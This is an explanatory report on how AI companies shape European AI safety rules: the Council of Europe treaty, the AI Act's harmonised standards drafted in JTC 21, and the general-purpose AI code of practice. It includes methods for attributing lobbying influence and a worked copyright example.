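# How industry participation in international standard-setting shapes AI safety provisions

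## Three ways AI safety rules are written, and what legal force each has

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) help write many of the rules that apply to them. They send employees to technical committees, comment on officials' drafts, and attend international negotiations as observers, who can usually speak or submit text but cannot vote. Other industries have done this for decades. Governments want the help because company engineers know how the products behave, but critics distrust it because the companies gain when a duty becomes narrower or easier to meet. The dispute matters most for safety provisions, the clauses that require someone to assess, reduce, report or submit to checks on an AI system's risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

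Europe's AI safety rules, some still in preparation, take three forms. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, negotiated a treaty called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which deals with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU's AI Act, a law in force since August 2024, relies on technical standards for much of its detail. For general-purpose AI models, such as those that power chatbots, the EU also has a code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, which developers may sign as a way to show that they comply with the Act. What a company can gain by helping to write the rules depends a good deal on which form they take.

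| | Who drafts | Who decides | Whom it addresses | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe treaty | Government delegations | States, which sign and ratify | States | Binding on states that ratify |
| Harmonised standard for the AI Act | Experts on a committee | National standards bodies vote; the European Commission accepts or refuses the result | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Voluntary, with a legal presumption in favour of those who follow it |
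| EU code of practice | Independent chairs | The chairs settle the text, EU bodies assess it, companies choose whether to sign | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Voluntary, as a way to show compliance |

### A treaty: states negotiate, sign and ratify

In treaty talks, governments decide the wording. A chair and a secretariat usually prepare a working text, delegations propose changes, and the final wording is what enough of them can accept. Companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) attend as observers. They can argue for a clause and submit draft language, but the clause enters the text only if a government takes it up. Companies can also lobby their own government before its delegation leaves for the talks, and the record of the talks shows less of this lobbying.

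Agreeing on a treaty's text does not bind any state. A state first signs the treaty to show that it intends to join. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it need not carry out the treaty until it ratifies it, which means formally accepting it as binding. In many countries, parliament votes before ratification. The AI treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and takes effect only after five states ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. A government can therefore spend years shaping a treaty and never join it, and the other delegations know this while they negotiate.

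After ratification, the AI treaty's duties fall on the state. They affect a company when the state passes a law to carry them out or applies an existing one. The treaty is also a framework convention, which sets general obligations and leaves each party wide freedom over how to meet them. The treaty's clauses therefore go through a second, domestic round of rule-making before they affect an AI company's daily practice, and the company can lobby again during that round.

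### A standard: experts draft, national bodies vote

A technical standard describes an agreed way to make, test or manage something. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. Their European counterparts are the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC), private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. In June 2021, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21. According to CEN-CENELEC, the Danish standards body runs the committee's secretariat, and the committee adopts texts from ISO and IEC as well as writing its own.

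The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that the experts who draft standards come from industry, civil society and academia and apply through their national standards bodies. A company therefore takes part through an employee or consultant whom a national body accepts as an expert, and NGOs can do the same. Four EU-funded organisations also represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in European standard-setting, but only the national bodies vote.

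An SC 42 standard has no legal force of its own in the EU. A firm may follow it because a customer asks for it or a contract specifies it. Some European standards have a stronger legal position because legislation refers to them. The European Commission traces this arrangement to the "New Approach" the EU adopted in 1985, under which product laws would contain only essential requirements, in general terms, and European standards would supply the technical detail. A harmonised standard is one that the European standards organisations write for this purpose at the Commission's request.

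### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The path of a harmonised standard starts with a standardisation request, a formal decision in which the Commission sets out which legal requirements the standards should cover. For AI, the Commission issued its first request to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and replaced it in 2025 with a version that refers to the finished Act. The work covers ten areas:

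- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency towards users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after a system reaches the market
- conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the requirements

Some of these look like ordinary engineering, but the request also asks for standards that help to minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the process with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, which concluded that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk systems. Such choices seem hard to avoid. A standard on data quality for a recruitment tool, for example,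 has to take some position on which groups to test for bias, which measurement cannot settle.

JTC 21's working groups then write drafts and look for consensus. When the European Commission answered the Ombudsman, it had seven officials registered with the committee as "European Counsellors", five of them from a unit of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The counsellors attend meetings and explain the law, but they do not vote or draft. CEN and CENELEC must also report to the Commission every six months, including on how well they have represented small firms and societal groups. In February 2025 the Commission had about a dozen officials review every draft. The reviewers found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

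Once a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC submit it to public enquiry, and anyone with an interest may comment through the national members. This is the main chance for people outside the committee to comment, because CEN and CENELEC's internal rules restrict working documents to the bodies taking part in the work. The national members then hold a formal vote, which is followed by a final internal approval.

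The standard then returns to the Commission, which checks it against the Act and the request. Among other things, the Commission checks that the wording is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, that others could reproduce the tests, and that the requirements apply to the product and its design, not to the competence or resources of the company that makes it. These criteria also matter for safety, because a regulator can do little with a test that gives a different result each time.

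If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that maps the standard's clauses to the law's articles. This citation gives the standard its legal effect. Under *Article 40* of the AI Act, a system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them (a "presumption of conformity"). The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. For example, a provider that follows a cited standard on human oversight does not have to persuade an authority that its oversight is good enough, because the authority has to show that it is not.

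A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. The Commission had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act when it replied to the Ombudsman, who had asked for an answer by 15 January 2026.

National standards bodies decide whether a standard exists and what it contains, and the Commission decides whether it has any legal effect. The Commission can refuse a text that does not match the legislation, but it says it has no power to rewrite the technical content of one that does. Participants in JTC 21 therefore have the most influence over choices that the Act leaves open, where several answers would pass the Commission's check.

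### Why a privately written standard counts as EU law

A dispute over building material in Dublin settled the legal status of harmonised European standards. James Elliott Construction had built a youth facility in Ballymun, laying its floors on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. After the floors and ceilings cracked and the building became unusable, the builder spent €1.5 million on repairs and sued Irish Asphalt. The Irish High Court found that the rock contained pyrite and that its sulphur content breached an Irish standard copied from a harmonised European one, EN 13242:2002. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU's court could interpret that standard, given that CEN, a private organisation, had written it.

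The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), answered that it could, because a harmonised standard of this kind "forms part of EU law". The court reasoned from the effects of compliance. The EU directive on construction products laid down essential requirements, and the standard gave them concrete technical form. Once the Commission had published the standard's reference, a product that met the standard was presumed to conform, could carry the CE mark and could circulate throughout the Union. Member states could not add their own requirements, and the court had ruled against Germany in 2014 for doing so. Because these advantages depended on the standard's content, its meaning had to be the same in every member state.

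The court reached this conclusion even though the standard was formally voluntary and privately written. Manufacturers could prove by other means that they met the directive, but the court held that this did not cancel the legal effects of following the standard. As for its private authorship, the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work, and the standard acquired its effects only when the Commission published the reference. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, reads the judgment as extending the court's jurisdiction and opening the way to closer contact between European judges and technical standardisation.

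Under the same ruling, however, EN 13242:2002 did not bind the Irish court on how or when a party had to prove that the rock did not meet the contract's requirements. The directive dealt with market access and left the rules of evidence in contract disputes to national law. By analogy, a company that follows a cited AI standard would have a strong position before a market regulator but a less certain one against a customer who sues.

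The ruling on sulphur in gravel is relevant to AI because Article 40 attaches a presumption to citation, just as the construction directive did. Both the European Ombudsman and the Commission treat the ruling as applying to the AI standards. In a second case, *Public.Resource.Org* of March 2024, the court repeated that harmonised standards form part of EU law and found an overriding public interest in access to them. Unlike a sulphur limit, which a laboratory can check, the AI standards touch on fundamental rights, so the private drafters of a text with legal effect now face questions that legislatures normally answer. Standards are voluntary, but the Ombudsman points out that following a harmonised standard can in practice be the only way for a company to show that it complies.

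The judgment has already changed how the Commission describes its own role. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the inquiry, that it was not responsible for what the standards organisations produce or how they produce it. The Ombudsman found this hard to reconcile with the case law. In its reply, the Commission accepted a duty of "detailed monitoring" and of checking the final drafts, but maintained that the technical content belongs to CEN and CENELEC. It also said that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions never do. On that reading, participants can no longer change the text by the time it becomes law.

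### A code of practice: chairs draft, participants comment, companies sign

The code is the newest of these procedures, and EU law has few precedents for it. Article 56 of the AI Act tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating codes of practice. The office may invite all providers of general-purpose models to help draw them up, while civil society, academia, other industry and independent experts "may support the process". The article does not specify who should write the text.

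In practice, the AI Office appointed unpaid independent experts, most of them specialists in computer science or AI governance, to chair the working groups, and 13 of them wrote the final text. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in the autumn of 2024. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, took written and oral comments on each, and delivered the final version in July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline. Participants never voted, and the chairs could in principle keep a rule that most participants disliked, whereas a standards committee has to look for consensus.

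That freedom had a practical limit, because a code needs signatories. The AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, also had to find the code adequate, and they published that finding on 1 August 2025. From then on, signatories could rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act. In its *General FAQ* on signing, the European Commission promises that enforcement for signatories will concentrate on whether they keep to the code. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but providers outside the code must show by other adequate means that they comply. The underlying duties come from the Act and bind providers whether or not they sign.

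Signing the code carries less legal weight than complying with a cited standard. Signing can help a company show that it complies with the law, but the authority does not have to presume that it does. The European Commission calls this presumption of conformity "unique to harmonised standards". That is slightly overstated, because *Article 41* of the AI Act gives the same benefit to those who follow common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself. The Commission may also give a code "general validity" across the Union by approving it through an implementing act, a binding decision that it takes under the supervision of member states. The Act does not specify how this would affect a company that has refused to sign.

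### Three texts with different addressees

The AI Act mainly covers high-risk AI systems, which the standards address, and general-purpose models, which the code addresses. The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with AI systems according to their use. Its central category, high-risk systems, covers uses such as recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI that works as a safety component in certain regulated products. Legislators added general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when they saw a technology whose uses nobody could list in advance.

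For these models, the legal test applies to the model itself. Under Commission guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, although the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* notes that this threshold is under review. Article 3 of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, significantly affects the EU market or matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights, and can spread at scale. The AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks. The code's Safety and Security chapter is written for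 these providers, who are in effect the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

The standardisation requests of 2023 and 2025 cover only high-risk systems. Article 40 also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and the Act treats the code as a stopgap until one exists. If the Commission requested one, the drafting of detailed rules for frontier models would pass from appointed chairs to a committee like JTC 21. For now, the high-risk standards are relevant to a frontier developer only if it also provides a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool built on its own model. If another firm builds the tool, that firm has the provider's duties.

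The rules also take effect at different times. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. After a July 2026 amendment to the Act, duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside products, according to Danish Standards in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The treaty will take longer to affect companies, because it addresses states and reaches companies through whatever those states enact.

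Of the three, only the code addresses frontier developers directly, which limits what a comparison can prove. If the treaty contains a loose duty to manage risk and the code a strict one, the reason could be that companies fought harder or more skilfully in the treaty talks. It could equally be that 46 or more states with different legal systems had to accept the treaty, whereas the code concerns a few dozen firms in one market. Comparing successive drafts of the same text is a more reliable way to see what participants changed, because the addressee and the legal form stay the same.

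## How to tell whether a participant changed a text

Comparing drafts shows what changed, but not who caused the change. New wording that matches a company's demand does not prove that the company caused it. Political scientists who study lobbying have worked on this problem for decades, mostly for ordinary legislation, and their methods also apply to treaties, standards and codes.

Many studies of influence start from Robert Dahl's 1957 definition of power, under which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. On that view, a participant influenced a rule if the rule would have read differently without that participant's efforts. Nobody can observe that alternative rule, so every method estimates it indirectly. Success is easier to observe than influence. A company succeeds whenever the outcome is close to what it wanted, even if it did nothing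 to bring that about.

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) sorts the methods into three groups: process tracing, attributed influence and preference attainment. Dür concluded that all three have shortcomings, but that researchers should not exaggerate the difficulty and can measure influence better by combining methods. Comparing drafts and searching for copied wording provide much of the evidence for all three.

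### Five methods and how they mislead

**Comparing successive drafts** shows where a text changed and roughly when, but mistakes are most likely when drafters move, split or merge clauses. The third draft of the EU code merged two copyright measures into one, as Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), who chaired the copyright work, explained in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. One half of the new measure kept a prohibition on copyright-infringing uses of a model, with a new exemption for free and open-source models. The other half, on models that memorise their training material, replaced "best efforts" with the weaker "reasonable efforts". *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl into lobbying over the code, mistakenly reports that the prohibition had become a promise of "reasonable efforts".

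**Preference attainment** compares the final text with each participant's stated demands. A researcher scores both on the same points and measures the distance between them. The method works on large numbers of documents, but it measures success rather than influence, and the score depends on the baseline. Suppose a company wants no outside audits, a draft requires them every year and the final text requires them every two years. The company lost relative to its ideal but gained something relative to the draft. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) showed that assessments of success also differ according to whether they take into account the reversion point, the situation that applies if negotiators adopt nothing. Participants also overstate their demands when they expect to bargain, which lowers their scores even when they get a good settlement.

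Even large studies can reach conflicting results. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts two U.S. studies. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues over four years and found no consistent relationship between lobbying resources and success. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the positions of leading interest groups with the outcomes of about 2,000 policy questions and concluded that those groups had influence.

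**Searching for copied wording** means looking for the same string of words in a submission and in the later text. A long, unusual string is good evidence that one came from the other or that both came from a common source, but a stock legal phrase is very weak evidence. Drafters who accept an idea often rewrite it, so a lack of shared wording proves little.

Shared wording between lobbying papers suggests that companies coordinated, but it doesn't show whether they influenced the drafters. In early 2025, a group of unnamed AI developers endorsed a confidential *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a separate paper in the German lobby register, includes an almost identical passage, beginning "Overly detailed technical documentation expectations raise significant concerns". Corporate Europe Observatory found the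 same kind of overlap between Google and Microsoft papers on discrimination risks.

**Interviews** can reveal what happened in private meetings. Researchers ask participants or officials who had influence, and Dür calls the result attributed influence. The answers may be biased, since a lobbyist may claim credit in front of clients and an official may prefer to look independent. Reputation can also affect the answers. *Explaining why public officials perceive interest groups as influential* covers 103 prominent interest groups and 28 EU legislative proposals from 2015 and 2016. It links perceived influence to the expertise and other capacities that groups offer, and also to whether officials regard them as insiders. An official may therefore credit a familiar company with a change that had several causes.

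**Process tracing** reconstructs a decision step by step, establishing who raised the point, who received it, when the text changed and what reasons the drafters gave. It is the best of the five methods at telling a cause from a coincidence, because each step should leave some evidence. But it is slow, covers one decision at a time and requires records that often stay private, such as a standards committee's working documents. Where evidence of a step is missing, the researcher can easily assume whatever fits the explanation.

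In another article, Dür adds that all of these methods face a further difficulty because influence takes different routes. A company may persuade the drafters directly or persuade a ministry that then persuades them, and a researcher who studies only one route will miss influence through the other.

### Other explanations for a match

When a demand and an outcome match, the participant may have caused the change. There are three common alternatives.

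*Others asked for the same thing.* The second draft of the code would have committed developers to make reasonable efforts to ensure "lawful access" to copyrighted material. The developers' joint paper asked the chairs to drop the commitment or merely encourage such efforts, and the chairs dropped it. But COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for users' rights in copyright, had earlier warned that the clause could lead to conflicting readings of EU law, and it welcomed the removal. The chairs could have acted on either objection or both.

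*The drafters might have changed the text anyway.* In the opening statement of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs warned that "significant updates will likely occur" before the third draft. They also put open questions to participants, and according to the joint paper, one of these already raised the possibility of removing large-scale discrimination from the list of systemic risks. When a company supports an option the drafters have already suggested, its support may decide the outcome or make no difference.

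Companies with regular access to drafters learn which changes the drafters already favor. They can then request one of those changes and report a success to headquarters or to their members. A successful request for an unlikely change is better evidence of influence.

### Influence that leaves no trace

All five methods work best on a proposal that somebody made and somebody else altered, and badly on one that never appeared. Drafters may leave out a strict clause because a company talked them out of it early, or because they expect, without being told, that companies will reject it.

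Comparing drafts of the code would not show whether a participant had persuaded the chairs to leave something out of the first one. The chairs published that draft in November 2024, after a consultation that closed in September and drew 427 submissions. Google's German subsidiary also sent the economics ministry an 11-page paper on the code on 23 October. In later rounds, too, the drafters could have adjusted the text to what they expected companies to accept. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

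Comparing drafts understates the influence of those who were involved earliest, including whoever supplied the first text. Researchers can recover part of this influence by asking drafters which options they discarded, or by looking for clauses that appear in comparable rules but are missing from the text. Neither method is conclusive, since a clause may be absent because the law gave no basis for it or because nobody thought of it.

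### "Reasonable efforts": a copyright example

*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a two-page paper in the German lobby register, recommends that opt-outs and due diligence be "subject to 'reasonable efforts'". Rightsholders use opt-outs to forbid the mining of their works, and due diligence here means checking the copyright status of datasets that a developer acquires from others. In the code's third draft, the clause on such datasets sets a standard of "reasonable efforts", which looks like a simple case of influence. Copyright is at most on the edge of AI safety, but the public record is full enough to test whether the paper influenced the draft.

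Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), the register's entry on lobbying over the code, lists Google Germany GmbH as the filer. The company sent the paper to the German finance ministry on 17 February 2025. The paper has no named author, so the entry shows who sent it but not who wrote it. CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the third draft to 11 March, 22 days later, so the order of events is consistent with the paper having influenced the draft.

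The recipient fits less well with the idea that Google's paper changed the code, because the finance ministry did not draft the code. A German official could have passed the point on, since the chairs met representatives of member states, but the register records only that Google sent the paper. Google could also reach the chairs more directly, through their workshops for model providers and their survey on the second draft, which closed on 15 January. The same day, Google Germany sent the economics ministry a 102-page paper.

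The bigger problem is that the phrase was already in the second draft, from December 2024, so the chairs cannot have taken it from a paper that Google sent two months later. The duty to check outside datasets goes back to the first draft, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Draft of the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reported. In the second draft, it appeared as Measure 2.3, whose title asked developers to "make reasonable efforts" to check whether datasets from third parties complied with copyright. One sentence in the measure required due diligence without qualification, but the three commitments that followed asked for "reasonable and proportionate efforts".

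| Clause | Second draft, December 2024 | What the companies wanted, February 2025 | Third draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets from third parties | Due diligence, with "reasonable efforts" to obtain and test assurances | Two-page summary: "reasonable efforts". Joint paper: removal | "Reasonable efforts" to learn whether web crawlers obeyed robots.txt |
| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | "Best efforts" | Two-page summary: "reasonable efforts". Joint paper: removal, or "reasonable efforts" | "Best efforts", with more conditions on which methods count |
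| Lawful access to protected works | "Reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure it | Joint paper: removal, or encouragement only | A promise not to circumvent paywalls and similar protections |

The third draft changed what a developer's "reasonable efforts" had to achieve under the dataset clause. Under the second draft, a developer buying a private dataset would have asked the seller about its contents' copyright status, lawful access and compliance with the legal exceptions, then checked whether the answers were plausible. Without adequate assurances, it would have assessed the dataset from its description and random samples. Under the third draft, the developer need only seek information on whether the crawlers that collected the material followed robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what automated visitors may not collect. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Copyright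 and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, also read this as a limit on the scope of the commitment. The change is a clear case of dilution, which means narrowing who or what a provision covers, turning a duty into an option, or removing the means of checking compliance.

The chairs kept "best efforts" for opt-outs, where the "reasonable efforts" requested in the two-page paper would have been new. The requested phrase that they did include was largely in place already.

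The developers' joint paper is a more promising candidate. Google Germany sent it to the digital ministry on 25 February. The companies asked for the complete removal of Measure 2.3, arguing that it went beyond both the AI Act and copyright law and reversed the burden of proof. The chairs cut the measure down in March. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* cites lawyers who say it was gone by July. The text moved towards the demand twice, and the demand was so ambitious that the companies could hardly have assumed it would succeed.

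It is harder to tell which company was responsible for the change. The *Key opportunities* paper contains the same request. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) lists 28 memberships for Google Germany, including the technology associations Bitkom and eco, so demands that look independent may share an origin. The chairs also received 336 submissions on the second draft, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and any of them could have contained the same point. But the chairs were not simply following a consensus, because rightsholders objected to "reasonable efforts" in a statement carried by the publishers' association STM. The rightsholders also complained that the drafters had largely ignored their comments.

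The chairs might have made some of the cuts to the measure even without industry participation. Peukert and Castets-Renard presented the new copyright section as a simpler and clearer version that kept the core elements, and some of the cuts fit that account. COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI* (2025) notes that the chairs deleted the performance indicators throughout the code, which removed the duty to document assurances from sellers. But simplification does not explain why they dropped the requirement that developers ask about copyright status or lawful access, since it would have fitted into one short sentence. The chairs may have come to accept the companies' legal argument, which would still be influence whether or not the argument was right.

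The companies did not get every change they wanted. In their joint paper, they asked the chairs to narrow the clause on piracy websites, but the lawyers in Digital Watch's report found that the final code requires active exclusion of infringing sites, whereas an earlier draft had called for reasonable efforts.

On this evidence, AI developers as a group probably helped shrink and then remove the dataset clause. The second draft rules out Google's two-page paper as the source of "reasonable efforts" in the code.

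### The test of attribution

To make a sound claim that a participant changed a text, a researcher needs a documented demand from that participant that predates the change. The text must then have moved toward that demand, judged by what the clause requires people to do, since a demand and a clause can share wording but require different things. The researcher also needs some evidence against rival explanations, for example that other participants pressed for the opposite, that the drafters had announced a different plan, or that the demand was too ambitious for the participant to have expected it to succeed.

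The same test applies to NGOs, governments and independent experts, who also tend to claim credit for changes. If the evidence shows only that a participant demanded a change and that the text then changed that way, the finding is a match, and influence is one possible explanation. A participant who fails the test may still have shaped the text before anyone wrote a draft.

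## Who sits and votes on the AI standards committees

JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, keeps its working drafts confidential, so outsiders cannot compare successive versions of a clause as they can with the code of practice. They can learn more about who takes part, who votes and who holds the leading posts. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Mélanie Gornet's doctoral thesis (2025), describes the committee from the inside. Gornet joined the French standards body in January 2023, attended the meetings of one working group, and interviewed 16 JTC 21 experts in 2024. Hélène Herman, a sociologist, joined her in conducting most of the interviews.

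### From a company's payroll to a national vote

JTC 21 works on two levels. Experts write and argue over the text in working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers. Above them, national delegations decide which projects to start and vote on the results. Each delegation takes its position from a "mirror committee", the group at its national standards body that follows JTC 21's work. A company with enough staff can be active on both levels and in several countries at once.

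To join the committee, a company must first join a national standards body. Most of these bodies charge an annual fee, which the expert's employer pays, although France exempts academics and small firms. A company may join the national body of every EU country where it has a branch, says Camille Dornier, formerly of the consumer organisation BEUC, in *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation of the committee. The fees are minor for a multinational. In countries where it has no office, a company may instead pay a consultant to sit on the national committee, according to several of the investigation's sources.

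The national body then nominates the company's experts to working groups. In these groups, anyone may submit a contribution, an editor compiles the comments and drafts the text, and a convenor runs the discussion. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the work often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on a topic such as risk management can submit it, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change.

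Committee work takes a lot of time. The head of a small firm told Gornet that a single working group took 300 hours a year. An academic who tried to follow both the European and the international committee spent up to 11 hours a week in meetings. Large companies pay people to do this, sometimes full-time, and some have a chief standardisation officer who decides which standards matter and how the company's experts should vote.

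The same employees also sit on the national mirror committees, where they help decide their country's position. A company with employees on the German, French and Irish committees can make the same case in all three before the delegations meet. Some employees also lead delegations. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three, including Ireland's.

This does not give Microsoft three votes, because the rules require heads of delegation to present the position their national committee has agreed. They still have some discretion, since plenary discussions often stray from the prepared agenda and they then have to improvise. Their tone also matters. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that a delegate can abstain "in a way that gets everyone else to object".

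Larger countries' votes count for more at CEN and CENELEC, whereas each country has one vote at ISO. The United Kingdom is still a full member of CEN and CENELEC, but a 2022 amendment to the EU's standardisation regulation allows only delegates of national bodies in the EU and the European Economic Area to take decisions on standards that the Commission has requested. The amendment does not restrict who employs those delegates, so an American company's employee could still represent Ireland.

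The committee works by consensus, so most decisions are not settled by a close vote. Gornet's interviewees understood consensus as broad support without sustained opposition, and put the necessary support at around two thirds of countries. Objectors also have to give reasons. Under these rules, it helps to have several people object at once, particularly if they appear to speak for different countries.

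### Why Annex III organisations can argue but not vote

The four EU-funded organisations in European standard-setting are Small Business Standards (SBS), the consumer association ANEC, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and the environmental coalition ECOS. They are called Annex III organisations after the part of the regulation that sets the conditions for them. They have no vote because the members of CEN and CENELEC are national bodies, and an organisation that represents consumers or workers across Europe is not part of any country's delegation.

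Civil society groups can take part in nearly all of the committees' work, but they cannot vote. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects*, a guide for these groups, explains that ANEC may send a representative to any committee or working group and give an opinion on whether to adopt a standard. Other NGOs can apply to become partner or liaison organisations, which lets them read working documents, submit technical contributions and comment on drafts.

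Like a company, an NGO that wants a share in a vote has to join a national body, and ANEC recommends this as one of the routes. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that representatives of SaferAI, a non-profit, attended JTC 21's November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen as members of national delegations. Earlier that year, ANEC used a foundation grant to train nine consumer experts from eight countries to work on AI standards at national and European level. Multinationals do something similar on a much larger scale.

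Limited funding restricts how much NGOs can participate. According to the European Commission, the EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 in operating grants, while SBS received €1.65 million in grants for specific activities. These sums cover every field of standardisation, from toys to machinery, so only part goes to AI. The Commission says EU funding mostly offsets the organisations' costs, but it also lists the cost of taking part among their main difficulties. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that gathering members' feedback while attending the meetings is a full-time job. An expert from another NGO waited nine months for access to the documents.

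*A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024), an earlier version of the interview study, found that experts from different kinds of organisation experience the work quite differently. Academics do much of it on top of their normal jobs, and because standards do not name their authors, the work adds little to their careers. Company experts usually arrive with colleagues who already know the rules.

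### Two counts with opposite majorities

Nobody has published a full list of JTC 21's members with their employers. CEN and CENELEC's internal platform lists each expert's name and appointing national body, but not their employer. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It also included people whose involvement was clear from other people's posts, and a few it found through conference pages and similar sources. By January 2025 it had identified 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for companies, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities and think tanks, and 13 for civil society organisations, while 29 fell into none of these groups.

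Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. But the European Commission, answering the Ombudsman's inquiry, cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched on 14 March 2025. According to the Commission, it showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Gornet's thesis also counts everyone registered with Working Group 4, which deals with foundational and societal aspects of AI.

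| Count | People covered | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory, January 2025 | 143 people linked to JTC 21 | LinkedIn and other public sources | Companies 38%, consultancies 17%, academia and think tanks 16%, civil society 9%, others 20% |
| Gornet, 2024 | 218 registered members of Working Group 4 | Membership list, with employers looked up online | Three in four from private bodies of all kinds; almost a third from transnational companies |
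| Inclusiveness task group, March 2025 | JTC 21 experts; the Commission gives no number of replies | Questionnaire | Civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" more than half |

The membership probably did not change enough to explain the gap, because the Observatory's count and the questionnaire were only about two months apart. Differences in who replied could explain more of it. A trade union representative chaired the task group, and civil society experts had an obvious reason to fill in a questionnaire about inclusiveness. Many company employees join only to read the documents and report back to their employer, and they may not have bothered to reply. The Commission does not give a response rate, and the full results are on the internal platform, so nobody outside the committee can tell how large this effect was.

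The word "independents" could also account for much of the gap. The Ombudsman had asked for separate figures on industry, private consultancies and other groups, but the Commission gave none for consultancies. A freelance consultant might well choose "independent" on a form. If all 24 consultants in the Observatory's sample of 143 people had done so, they and the academics, think tanks and civil society would together have made up 42 per cent of it. If 12 of the 29 people in no listed group came from public authorities, adding them would have produced a majority.

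Whether consultants count as industry depends on who pays them, which is often impossible to find out. Several of Gornet's interviewees said that large companies hire consultants to take part on their behalf and that these consultants name only their own firm. Other consultants use standards work to win clients, or run small firms with interests of their own. Counting them all as corporate overstates what is known, but calling them "independent" is worse because it implies that they have no client with a stake in the text.

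The Observatory's sample may contain too many consultants and too few company staff. The Observatory saw no reason to assume a bias in what people report about themselves, but consultants sell their expertise, so they have much more reason to advertise committee work on LinkedIn than a company employee who quietly follows the discussions. It is also uncertain how much of the committee the sample covers, because counts of its experts differ. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, mentions more than 200 registered experts, whereas CEN-CENELEC reports that the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, spoke of over 1,000 in July 2025. The larger figure may include members of the national mirror committees.

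In the same January response, the European Commission acknowledged that "industry still represents the majority of participants" and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. The Commission had no official figures at the time, so this was an informed impression rather than a separate count. It is still useful evidence because Commission officials follow the committee's work and the admission did not help the Commission's case. The Commission added that there were clearly more civil society experts than for other safety legislation.

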